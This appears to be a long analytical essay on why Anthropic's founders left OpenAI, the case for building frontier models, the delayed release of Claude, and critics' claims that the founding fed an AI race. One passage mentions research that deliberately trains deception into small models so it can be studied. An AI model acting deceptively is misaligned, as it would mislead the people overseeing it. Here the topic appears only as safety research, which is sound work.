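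The pandemic probably mattered less. Hagey and Jin mention that by late 2020 Covid had reduced everyone to meeting by video call. This could plausibly have deepened the split, since people who never meet by chance have fewer opportunities to make up after a quarrel, and a faction can talk all day in a private channel without anyone noticing. But the shouting match between Altman and the Amodeis took place in person at the office in early 2020, and none of the founders mentioned remote work in the explanations described earlier.

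These practical causes explain why people who had long held both beliefs left only in late 2020. Amodei had wanted to leave before, but in 2019 GPT-3 was unfinished, he didn't have a full team, and his alternative was a job with someone who doubted his main idea. By late 2020 he had a better alternative and less hope of changing OpenAI from inside. Altman's refusal then probably determined when the group left. Belief in scaling helps explain why its members thought a new company was worth the trouble, but there is little direct evidence that this belief made them choose December.

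### What the missing documents could show

The published accounts describe several documents without reproducing them. If Amodei wrote down his conditions, or Altman his answer, those records would show how close they came to a deal and whether Amodei asked for anything about the pace of research. The full text of Amodei's memo might contain a forecast. The exit agreement would show what the founders most wanted to take with them.

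A 2019 message from Kaplan proposing the company would also be useful. It could confirm the year and show his reasons, which we currently have only from two paraphrases of another writer's account. If he wrote that AGI was coming and that they had to be ready, the urgency explanation would be much better supported.

The BATNA channel would probably be the most revealing source. Slack messages are dated, so anyone with access could see whether the seven began planning before or after Altman turned Amodei down. They could also see whether the group worried about how little time it had or talked mostly about Altman.

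## Why start a frontier company instead of doing safety research elsewhere?

Distrust of Altman was a good reason to leave OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to build models that competed with OpenAI's. Building them takes enormous sums of money, and it added another laboratory to a race that already worried the founders. They had alternatives. Amodei had considered DeepMind, Kaplan was already a professor, and donors who feared AI were funding safety research.

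According to Z Finance, Amodei has long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. That distrust might be a reason to start a rival company, whatever research it did, so that OpenAI would not be alone at the frontier. But the founders' public case for starting Anthropic is mostly about safety research.

### The case for building large models

Anthropic made the fullest early version of that case in *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the month it began selling its Claude models. It wrote that its founders started the company because AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, and because they were not confident that this would go well. It added that the change could start "soon – perhaps in the coming decade".

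This is the closest the founders have come to giving urgency as a motive. However, it is a motive for starting Anthropic and doesn't explain why they left OpenAI. Anthropic also published this statement more than two years after the event.

The argument has four premises: powerful AI may come soon; some safety problems appear only in large models; researchers who want to study those models properly have to build them; and a frontier lab can influence how companies and governments behave.

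Anthropic based its "soon" on rough estimates of growth in compute. It estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years. It thought this growth, together with the scaling laws, supported a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

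By the 2020 scaling law, the 250-fold increase in compute that produced GPT-3 lowers a model's error by about 24%, and the next, 1,000-fold increase would lower it by about 29%. Anthropic admitted that whether this would reach human level was a matter of intuition. A 10% chance of reaching it is not high, but it is enough to matter to someone who thinks the outcome could be catastrophic.

The founders were probably less sure of very rapid AI progress in 2020 than in 2023. Anthropic wrote that many of its staff had thought such progress quite likely ever since the discovery of scaling laws. But in 2019 five possible "walls" still seemed capable of stopping it: handling images as well as text, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transferring skills between tasks, and long-term memory. Several had been overcome by 2023, which made most of the staff more confident.

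The case for starting a frontier company because powerful AI is coming soon also assumes that someone will build it even if the founders don't. Anthropic later wrote "if powerful AI is coming regardless", in a passage that Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted with some scorn. Karpf (2026) rejects this assumption in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable and regulation changes what is profitable.

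The founders' premise mostly holds despite Karpf's point. It requires only that seven people could not have stopped AI by refusing to build it, and in 2020 both OpenAI and DeepMind would have carried on. Karpf's point is a stronger objection to starting a company rather than a campaign, since the founders could have spent those years pressing for regulation.

Anthropic gave four reasons why safety research needs large models:

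- The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue with each other and a person judges.
- Researchers who care about future models have to see how safety properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expected to get only from large models.

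None of these reasons involves a date. They would be just as good if AGI were fifty years away.

Outsiders could already use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, so Anthropic also had to explain why it could not just be a customer. It said in a footnote that an API is not enough for interpretability, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning. A customer cannot see the numbers inside the network or freely change them.

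Researchers outside frontier laboratories could also get that access, but later. In May 2022 Meta gave researchers the weights of OPT, a language model the size of GPT-3, about two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. A two-year delay matters little if AGI is decades away, but it takes up a fifth of the remaining time if AGI is one decade away.

The claim about influence got the least space in 2023. Anthropic hoped to make public commitments about safety, and to warn the world's institutions if AI turned out to be impossible to control. Such warnings take time to have an effect. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. If governments move that slowly while AI advances quickly, a laboratory that wants to influence them has to start early.

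| Premise | Does it depend on time being short? | If AGI were decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI may come soon | Entirely | It would be false |
| Some safety problems appear only in large models | No | Still true, but researchers could wait until such models were cheap |
| Studying them properly means building them | Partly | Outsiders would get similar models after a delay they could afford |
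| A frontier laboratory can influence norms and policy | Partly | Still true, but a later laboratory could do the same |

The argument for building large models immediately, rather than just studying them, depends on urgency. Someone who accepted the rest of the argument but not the urgency could reasonably have taken a university job in 2021 and waited for the models to become available.

### Would smaller models have been enough?

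Much of the best evidence that safety researchers could have done without frontier models comes from Anthropic. Before the company existed, some of its team had found parts of image-recognition networks that they could understand as small circuits. At Anthropic they extended this work to small language models and discovered a mechanism that seemed to account for a significant share of in-context learning, the few-shot ability that had made GPT-3 striking.

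Anthropic also planned to train dangerous traits, such as deception, into small models. Small models are too weak to do much damage with these traits, so researchers can isolate the traits and study them. The company said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. This work did not need a large model, which would have been too dangerous to use.

Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and change in sudden, unpredictable ways. A circuit or safety method that works in a small model may not work in a large one, and researchers need both models to check. GPT-3's few-shot learning was a recent example of an ability that researchers could not have studied properly in GPT-1. This is a fair argument against working only on small models.

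But it shows that researchers need large models, and a large model can still be well behind the best. Anthropic said it worried that too much caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". How far behind a two-year delay would put them depends on how fast compute is growing. Anthropic described the growth its staff noticed in the 2010s as tenfold a year. At that rate, two-year-old models were trained with a hundredth of the compute used for the newest ones. Sevilla and colleagues later estimated that compute for very large models doubles every 9.9 months, which would put the older models at a little under a fifth. They might lack the abilities that matter most at the faster rate, but would probably be good enough for a lot of research at the slower one.

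The objection gains support from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria".

The models that Anthropic could train in 2021 were weaker still. If he is right, the founders could not have learned much from them about deception or loss of control, the problems that most needed a frontier model. But he made the comparison while arguing against a pause, so he had a reason to play down what researchers could have done with the time. The founders could still learn about bias, unreliability and how to train a model on human preferences, and in 2022 Amodei said that some models already had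 a few of the worrying properties of future ones.

Probably the best defence of founding Anthropic as early as 2021 is that a company needs years to hire people, buy chips and learn to train large models, so one that waits for models worth studying will get to them late. This argument depends heavily on urgency. If the founders had had decades, they could have started the company once the models were worth studying.

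### Christiano's choice

Paul Christiano had worked on the same problems as the founders, but he left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, rather than a frontier company. He had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Olah and others in 2016. *Neuron Makers*, a history of the field, credits him with helping to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

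Christiano's choice shows that someone could take the dangers of AI very seriously and know OpenAI from the inside without concluding that he had to build a competitor. Anthropic's founders must have differed from him in some other way, perhaps because they put more weight on experiments with large models or were better at them. Christiano's centre began with theoretical research, which needs little compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were experts in measuring and training very large models, and would have had much less to contribute at a small theory group.

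The comparison is less helpful on timing, partly because one man's career is a very small sample. Also, people who expect AGI in forty years might choose theory because theory has time to mature, but people who expect AGI in ten might still choose theory if they think nobody else is doing it.

Later events are a better test of the founders' premises. Christiano's centre started a second project to evaluate whether models had dangerous abilities, the work for which *Neuron Makers* mentions it. The evaluators tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, using access the companies gave them. The project then became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano went on to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

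So a researcher could get access to frontier models, and influence policy, without building anything. That access was limited and the companies could withdraw it, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning about APIs. By September 2026, though, Amodei was proposing that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others.

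That can support either side. Evaluators could eventually do much of this work from outside, but they needed a frontier company to volunteer such deep access, which a nonprofit could not have offered. But OpenAI had let the evaluators test GPT-4, so they could have started without Anthropic.

### A laboratory of fifty people

In his memo, Amodei set the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market, but To Vima does not explain what he was dividing up. It could have been money, staff time or something looser, such as priorities.

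The difference matters because researchers can study the same model that the company sells, so the cost of training it could be counted as either research or commercial spending. A company could keep to a 75/25 split in its staffing and still train the most powerful model in the world. The memo shows that Amodei did not want sales to run the company, but it sets no limit on the size of the company's models.

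With enough chips, a team of about fifty could have competed with any frontier laboratory at the time, although the plan for a team that size looks more modest. OpenAI had only about sixty staff in 2017, and the GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. 量子位 adds that the founders wanted to keep the team small by hiring exceptionally able people, and to concentrate on large models and safety.

Money is a better guide to the founders' ambitions than headcount. Amodei estimated that AGI would cost $10 billion, or $200 million for each of Anthropic's fifty employees. He may have meant that Anthropic would spend this itself, in which case he was planning to enter the race with a very small staff. Or he may have been estimating what some richer company would spend while Anthropic studied the problem on a smaller scale. It is unclear from the two summaries of Roose's article which he meant.

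Anthropic's plan was race entry, if that means starting a new organisation that competes to build frontier models, whatever the motive. The company announced in 2021 that it would build large-scale AI systems, and its founders were among the few people who knew how. That does not mean its founders wanted to lead. Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should not race ahead of the others. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a critic's claim that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic was accusing Anthropic of breaking with that impression, because it later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the claim is true, it is also evidence that the founders at first meant to follow other developers.

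Staying just behind the leading AI company is nearly as expensive as leading. If the leader uses ten times as much compute each year, a company that wants to stay exactly one year behind has to increase its compute at the same rate. It will soon need more money than donors can give, and will then have to find investors who expect a return, customers, or both. The founders had helped discover the scaling laws and could have worked this out better than almost anyone, so the plan for a fifty-person laboratory is slightly puzzling. Perhaps they expected to reach AGI, or to learn what they needed, before the bills became too large.

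Anthropic grew from 160 employees in the summer of 2023 to several thousand by the winter of 2025, according to 龙. Z Finance reports that Amodei has little interest in capital markets but has had to keep raising tens of billions of dollars to buy compute. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing some of the allies who helped make it. One of the founders has called this growth a disaster of success, a phrase that 龙 attributes to Daniela Amodei and 量子位 to Clark. In 龙's version, Daniela Amodei also wonders whether the company might accidentally make things worse, for instance by thinking it understood safety when it did not.

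This growth suggests that a small laboratory was never likely to stay both small and at the frontier, but it doesn't prove that the founders secretly wanted a giant company in 2021.

### The argument in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei (2026) restated the theory that led him to found Anthropic and wrote that it had not changed. The theory holds that the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, so its probability is not fixed. A company that builds carefully can therefore reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own. Those companies can adopt its published safety methods, compete with it for staff who care about safety, and face a better-informed public. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top".

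In 2023, a "major reason" for Anthropic to exist was the need to do safety research on frontier models. In 2026, Amodei reaches the same conclusion but justifies the company mostly by its influence on its rivals.

This partly answers an old complaint from Matuschak, who wrote in notes on *Core views on AI safety* that he found it unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist or why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. He was a little too harsh on the last point, since Anthropic had suggested, though only in one sentence of a long document, that other developers might invest more in alignment research if it made models more valuable.

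Amodei now says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own observation, and he doesn't give figures or name a company that changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead everyone about how much it matters.

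The mechanism would not have worked for Christiano because it needs a company that the best candidates think compares well with OpenAI and Google. That probably means a company with frontier models, though not necessarily the very best one. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and in the main text that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and he doubts that this is a good tradeoff when it could run the race to the top from second place.

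Amodei's view of how to respond to the speed of AI has changed more. In 2023 Anthropic treated that speed as a reason for careful people to get hold of large models quickly. In 2026 he thinks AI is moving faster than ever and wants companies to slow down. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

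People who have to reach the frontier before they can do useful work will hurry to get there and then want as much time as possible, so the two positions are compatible. The positions are also convenient for Anthropic, because a general slowdown is easier to accept for a company that, as Karpf notes, is currently winning.

Amodei also insists that the Race to the Top is not a contest to finish safe AI before someone else finishes dangerous AI. In his retelling, the founding theory has no deadline, so someone could have accepted all of it and started Anthropic in 2018 or in 2023. He was asking the whole industry to slow down when he wrote this, so he had good reason to leave out any haste of his own, but his theory still differs from the one Anthropic published in 2023, in which "soon" was the first premise.

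## Did the new company act as if time were short?

The founders' conduct before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps test both versions of the founding theory, because they were committing money and staff when few people outside the field had heard of them.

A company can rush to train large models, publish safety research or sell products while delaying the other two. Founders who expected dangerous AI soon would have wanted large models and safety results early. They would have had mixed feelings about products, which fund compute but also give rivals a reason to speed up.

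### Money and people

Anthropic said in May 2021 that the $124 million from its first round would pay for its research plan and for "prototypes of reliable and steerable AI systems". It was hiring researchers, engineers and operations staff. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), a Time profile, seven more people from OpenAI joined soon after the seven founders. That makes 14, matching Tech Brew's count in June 2021.

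The second funding round came eleven months after the first. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the announcement to 29 April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and Perrigo puts FTX's share at $500 million. Anthropic said it would use the money to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of compute.

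| Date | Staff | Total raised | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 7 founders | Nothing yet | None |
| Mid-2021 | About 14 | $124 million | Prototypes planned |
| April 2022 | About 40 | $704 million | Language models trained to be helpful and harmless |
| Summer 2022 | About 50 | $704 million | Claude trained but not released |
| Summer 2023 | 160 | Over $1 billion | Claude on sale |

Anthropic didn't say in either announcement how much of the money was for compute, but it must have been most of it. Even if each employee had cost $1 million a year, which is probably too high for 2022, $704 million would have paid forty people for more than 17 years. A company that meant to do theory, or to study only small models, would have had no use for that much money. Amodei said in 2023 that the most expensive models cost $100 million. At that price, the first two rounds would have paid for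 about seven of them if Anthropic had bought nothing else.

So the founders were serious about training large models, but their fundraising shows less clearly whether they were in a hurry. They raised nearly five times as much in the second round as in the first, within a year, which suggests haste. But Bankman-Fried, who invested $500 million, identified as an effective altruist, and such donors were unusually generous to AI safety in those years. Founders with plenty of time might also have accepted his money, since the offer might not come again.

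The staff nearly tripled between mid-2021 and April 2022, but the company's funds grew faster. The one-year ban on recruiting from OpenAI explains some of the difference, and the founders' plan for a lab of about fifty people may too.

### The first models and papers

Anthropic published its first papers in December 2021, eleven months after it incorporated. The largest language model in them had 52 billion parameters, under a third as many as GPT-3, which was then a year and a half old. This was quick work for a new company, but it did not put Anthropic in the lead on scale.

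By the time of the second round, Anthropic could list several lines of research:

- It had partly reverse-engineered small language models and begun similar work on large ones.
- It had developed basic methods for making large models "helpful and harmless", and then improved the results with reinforcement learning.
- It had released a dataset that other laboratories could use to train models closer to what people want.
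- It had analysed sudden changes in what large models can do, and their effects on society.

A company that thought it had two years left would not have produced this list. Reverse-engineering small models is slow, basic science that might take a decade to become useful. The work on helpful and harmless models is more ambiguous, because it addresses a real safety problem but is also much of what a company needs to turn a text predictor into a chatbot that people will pay for. A team could have spent 2021 in much the same way whether it was in a hurry to do safety research or to build a product.

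The dataset helps a little to tell them apart. Anthropic gave it away before it had anything to sell, and competitors could use it to improve their own chatbots. That would be odd for a company whose main aim was to get to market first. It makes more sense if the founders also wanted other laboratories' models to behave better, and did not want to wait until they had other kinds of influence.

Amodei sounded unhurried at the time. He said the company was "gradually assembling the pieces" of usable AI systems. His sister said they had built the organisation and were concentrating on its culture and governance. Both were speaking in a funding announcement, though, where executives tend to sound calm whatever they think.

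### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

If the founders hurried at anything, it was building Claude. Anthropic finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022, about a year and a half after it incorporated, and Perrigo describes it as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. For comparison, 27 months passed between OpenAI's introduction of GPT-3 and the end of training for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was probably a much bigger undertaking.

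Anthropic did not hurry to sell Claude. Singh describes staff discussing on Slack whether to release it. Some wanted to wait because they feared that a successful chatbot would push other laboratories to rush out their own, with less testing each time. Amodei shared this fear enough to hold Claude back and keep testing it internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic did not formally introduce Claude until 14 March 2023.

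Amodei has explained the decision in much the same way ever since. He told Kamath in February 2026 that the company worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and "not give us enough time" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026). According to NDTV's report of the interview, he also thought other companies might have felt pressured to launch models without proper safety checks.

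The delay in releasing Claude fits the urgency explanation reasonably well, as long as the urgency was about getting safety work done before AGI arrived rather than about beating OpenAI to it. People sometimes cite the delay as proof that the founders were in no rush. It is good evidence that they were in no rush to sell, but Amodei's reason for waiting was itself about time. Someone who expects AGI in ten years can spare less time for a chatbot race than someone who expects it in forty, and so has more reason to keep a good chatbot private.

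Amodei compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. Two prisoners would do better if both stayed silent, but each is tempted to betray the other. AI companies would likewise all gain time for testing if they all waited, but any one of them could profit by releasing first. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic because waiting quietly could delay a race that it would have started itself, but did little to stop another company from starting one. Hardly anyone outside the business had heard of Claude, so OpenAI's leaders were under no public pressure to match Anthropic's restraint.

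### Other reasons to wait

All of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, when having held back a rival product made Anthropic look good. The fear of a race may have been sincere, and the account of the Slack discussion suggests that staff did talk about it. But Anthropic also had other reasons to wait.

Anthropic had raised $580 million only a few months earlier and did not need revenue from a public chatbot. It also had about 50 people, most of them presumably hired for research, and running a chatbot would have taken up many of them.

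No one knew in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be. Even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Delaying the release of its own chatbot may have looked to Anthropic like putting off a modest product launch, though in hindsight it looks like a sacrifice of billions of dollars. A company can put off a modest launch without being very worried about the world.

Long testing was also fairly normal. OpenAI held GPT-4 back from August 2022 until 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic introduced Claude, so both companies kept their best model from the public for roughly seven months. OpenAI released a weaker model in the meantime, which Anthropic chose not to do.

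The end of the delay is harder to interpret than the beginning, because by then FTX had gone bankrupt, on 11 November, and ChatGPT had come out nineteen days later. In *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant asked why Anthropic was deploying Claude at all, and whether it was just to pay for research. Another doubted this, given how much money the company had. A third said from memory that Claude had its first limited release about two months after FTX's bankruptcy and a month before Google invested $300 million.

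That order of events would fit a company that had lost its biggest backer and needed something to show new investors. Anthropic had already received FTX's money, and FTX's creditors later sold the shares, but Anthropic had lost the prospect of more funding from FTX. That would matter a great deal to a company that expected each model to cost several times as much as the last. Once ChatGPT was out, though, the original reason for waiting had mostly gone, so Anthropic might have released Claude that winter even if FTX had been thriving. According to Singh, partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months before the March launch, which suggests that Anthropic changed course soon after ChatGPT appeared, or had begun to do so before.

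### What the delay cost

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "very commercially expensive", and Perrigo estimated that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Neither explains how to arrive at a figure, which would be hard because Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did, and fifty people might have struggled to keep it running for millions of users. Anthropic clearly lost the chance to be the company whose chatbot most people tried first, but it recovered well enough to list its shares four years later.

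Amodei was less certain whether the delay had done any good. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said in 2024. "But it's not totally clear-cut." The race still began, perhaps a few months later than it would have without the delay.

How much Amodei expected to lose matters for judging his motives. Knowingly giving up billions in 2022 would have taken a strong fear of a race, while much weaker worries would have been enough to make him give up a few months of modest sales. He could have guessed that a chatbot would be valuable, since he expected large models to transform the economy, but there is no sign that he foresaw how suddenly it would become so.

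### The pitch of 2023

A few months later, Anthropic's pitch to investors sounded much more like a race. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch deck in which the company predicted that those who "train the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Observations* (2023) notes that the company planned to raise $5 billion over two years and spend most of it on frontier models.

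This is the most specific deadline in Anthropic's early record. Under it, the company had two or three years to join the leading AI developers or be shut out for good. The reasoning was presumably that a company with the best models earns the most money and can use those models to help build the next ones, so its lead grows with each generation.

A pitch deck is a sales document, however, and investors like to hear that the winner will take everything and that they must decide now. The word "anyone" in the prediction is also ambiguous. It may have meant OpenAI, or newcomers who could no longer afford to enter. And a company could train the best model in the world without releasing it, so the pitch does not strictly contradict Amodei's 2022 remark that Anthropic should not race ahead of others, though it does conflict with the spirit of that remark.

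In July 2023 Amodei gave a similar date to a US Senate hearing, saying that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" might exist as soon as 2025, as Perrigo reports. He was not seeking investment from the senators, which makes it likelier that he believed the timetable in the deck, at least roughly. Mowshowitz was troubled that Amodei presented it to senators as a danger while Anthropic presented it to investors as an opportunity. He thought the story for investors might well prove true in practice, whatever Anthropic's leaders wanted to believe about their reasons.

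Mowshowitz also noticed that by mid-2023 Anthropic had not promised to help a rival that was close to AGI, although Amodei had championed that promise in OpenAI's charter. He suggested that the promise is attractive to a company that expects to be ahead, and much less so to one that expects to be behind people it does not trust. On that reading, distrust of OpenAI still influenced the founders' decisions two and a half years after they left, and outweighed their wish to avoid a race.

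### Reading 2023 back into 2020

The pitch deck is weak evidence of why the founders left OpenAI, because almost any frontier company would have behaved this way in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had shown that chatbots could attract a huge audience, Google and Microsoft were putting money into the field, and the cost of a competitive model was climbing. Founders who had left OpenAI purely because they disliked Altman would have needed billions by then, and would have written much the same pitch as founders who had left because they feared that AGI was five years away.

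Their beliefs also had time to change, as several of the "walls" that Anthropic's staff had seen in 2019 fell. Someone who in 2020 thought rapid progress was about as likely as not could have become convinced of it by the time the deck was written, and only then started to hurry.

Even Anthropic's description of itself had changed since 2021, when Amodei expected the company to focus on research at first. When it announced its third funding round in May 2023, it said it looked forward to improving its "API and chat products", and advertised that customers could give Claude hundreds of pages to read at once. A partner at Spark Capital who specialised in fast-growing software companies joined the board.

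## What do critics mean when they call the founding a hurried entry into a race?

Most of Anthropic's critics complain that people who feared a race to build AGI started another company that had to take part in it. That complaint would apply almost as well to a company founded calmly in 2023, and few critics object that the founders were in too much of a hurry. But critics often discuss the founders' fears, their departure and the later competition together, so a reader can easily conclude that the company was founded out of urgency and then started the race.

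That story combines three claims:

- The founders acted when they did because they thought time was short (motive).
- They should have foreseen that a new laboratory would intensify competition (foresight).
- The new laboratory did intensify competition (effect).

Evidence about motive has to come from what the founders said and did around 2020, or from people who were with them. Foresight depends on what a well-informed person could have predicted then. To show an effect, critics need to identify something a rival did that it would have done later or not at all without Anthropic.

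There is better evidence that Anthropic's founding intensified the race than that urgency motivated it, and the first does not establish the second. If the founders had expected AGI in 2080 and left only because they could not stand Altman, they might still have built a chatbot, and OpenAI would still have wanted to beat them to market. If they had left in a panic about AGI but run out of money within a year, their urgency would not have affected the race.

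### "Moderate accelerationists"

One critic in the AI safety community calls Dario Amodei and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists". In Silicon Valley, an accelerationist usually wants AI to advance as fast as possible, a position that Hao traces in *Gods and Demons* to a joke about effective altruists. The critic accepts that Amodei's group differed in worrying about safety and trying to delay releases, but argues that it sped up AI anyway.

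Hao describes Amodei's position in similar terms, as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". On this view, a careful lab should build the most capable model first, keep it private, and use its lead to make the model safe before anyone catches up. In another chapter of *Empire of AI*, she reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the best chips at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually.

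For this to work, the company must not sell the model or let competitors learn enough to catch up. The critic argues that OpenAI met neither condition, since it soon sold access to GPT-3 and Amodei's team published its methods. Anthropic then competed on what its models could do. In 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In October 2024, by the critic's account, Anthropic became the first company to release an agent that could operate a web browser. The critic admits that none of this was a major advance on what other companies had.

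These arguments are about conduct. As for motive, the critic says the group believed that if it did not scale up language models, another company soon would. That belief is a reason to hurry, but the pressure comes from competitors rather than from the expected arrival of AGI.

Some people at OpenAI saw "hardware overhang" as a reason to build large models early. If AI develops slowly while chips keep improving, someone may later use a huge stock of chips at once and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They thought building large models early would make progress more gradual and give society time to adjust. Christiano has written that this argument was common in OpenAI's early days, and he thinks in hindsight that the effect was real. The critic replies that early scaling also increases demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them. It is unclear which effect is larger, but a founder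 who accepted the argument might have wanted to scale quickly even if AGI was decades away.

### The narrowing window

Hao comes closest to tying the founding to urgency. In *Empire of AI* she describes Amodei asking a few colleagues whether they had to keep fighting for better safety practices at OpenAI or could leave and pursue their own vision. After several discussions they decided that if they were going to leave, they had to do it almost immediately, because the window for building a competitor was closing. One person who left with Amodei told her that, because of the scaling laws, the requirements for training frontier models would keep going "up and up and up", so anyone who wanted to leave and do something was "on a clock".

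This is the most direct evidence that urgency about scaling affected the timing. It comes from someone who took part and who linked the scaling laws to the founding date, which Amodei did not do in any of the interviews described earlier.

It is still one anonymous person's recollection, and in it, time pressure mattered only to people who already wanted to leave. Hao attributes that wish largely to Altman, who, she writes, had treated OpenAI's decisions about Microsoft and GPT-3 as settled while letting opponents believe they had a real say. On her account, the group wanted to leave out of distrust, and the rising cost of scaling was a reason to leave soon.

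At the growth rates described earlier, and with chip prices unchanged, a company that could start with $124 million in 2021 would have needed roughly $290 million to $1.4 billion to be in the same position if it had waited a year.

Hao's source was talking only about the price of joining the frontier, so someone could accept this arithmetic without expecting dangerous AI soon. Many of the founders probably worried about both the price and dangerous AI arriving soon. Anthropic made a similar argument to investors in 2023, and that pitch is slightly better evidence of the founders' thinking in 2020 now that someone who left has described the same reasoning.

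Hao's account also differs from Roose's on who first suggested a new company. Hao writes that Amodei suggested it to Kaplan, but according to summaries of Roose's article, Kaplan suggested it to Amodei in 2019. The two accounts may describe different conversations.

Hao does not treat haste as the founders' main fault. She thinks Amodei wanted to follow his principles and get away from Altman, but also to have more control over AI so he could develop it according to his own values. In *Gods and Demons* she adds that the people who feared AI and the people who wanted it faster both treated AGI as nearly inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it themselves.

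She also argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance, since it pursued scale and secrecy just as hard. This goes too far, because Anthropic kept Claude from the public when it could have released it, though her point about scale is harder to answer.

### Fear of one another

In *The Clause That Can't Fire*, Herbst (2026) argues that the laboratories cannot stop racing because of how each was founded. They race, he writes, because they are afraid of one another. For a decade, people inside them argued about who would control AI, with particular rivals in mind, such as Hassabis, Musk and Altman. He thinks they have only recently become as afraid of the models as they are of their rivals.

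The critic who calls the founders accelerationists sees the same pattern. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind under Google, and the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Each company first raised money from people who cared about safety, then came to depend on a technology giant. Both writers describe a race that began with distrust, so their criticism supports the governance explanation better than the urgency one.

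Herbst cites a count of pronouns in interviews as evidence that the fear has changed. Four researchers referred to AI as "they" about four times in ten in interviews up to early 2026, and seven times in ten that September. He acknowledges that the interviewers' questions may explain some of the increase. None of the four was a founder of Anthropic, so the count is also weak evidence about the founders. Amodei's safety team reportedly worried in 2019 that GPT-3 might reach AGI, so at least some of this group feared the technology itself well before the change Herbst describes.

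The most prominent recent accusation of racing concerns the companies' current conduct. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post drew 159 million views. Coxon had spent only three years at the two companies, so he knew how they had behaved recently but had not seen Anthropic's founding. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that the founders thought they had "at best an outside shot" at steering the world to a better outcome. People who think their odds are that low can still enter a race because they believe time is short, or because they dislike whoever is winning.

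### Doubts among supporters

Some of Anthropic's early supporters worried from the beginning that it would add to the competition. When Jaan Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, he contacted him immediately and went on to lead the first funding round. In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Tallinn said he had been of two minds. He was glad to have a company focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation". He had invested in more than a hundred technology companies, including DeepMind, hoping to displace investors who did not care about the dangers.

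Tallinn was describing his doubts two years later, when a race was plainly under way, but his actions in 2021 suggest that they were real. Instead of taking a seat on Anthropic's board, he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. Tallinn wanted somebody there who shared his worries. He has also said that he hesitated because investing would signal approval, and that he discussed this at the time with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

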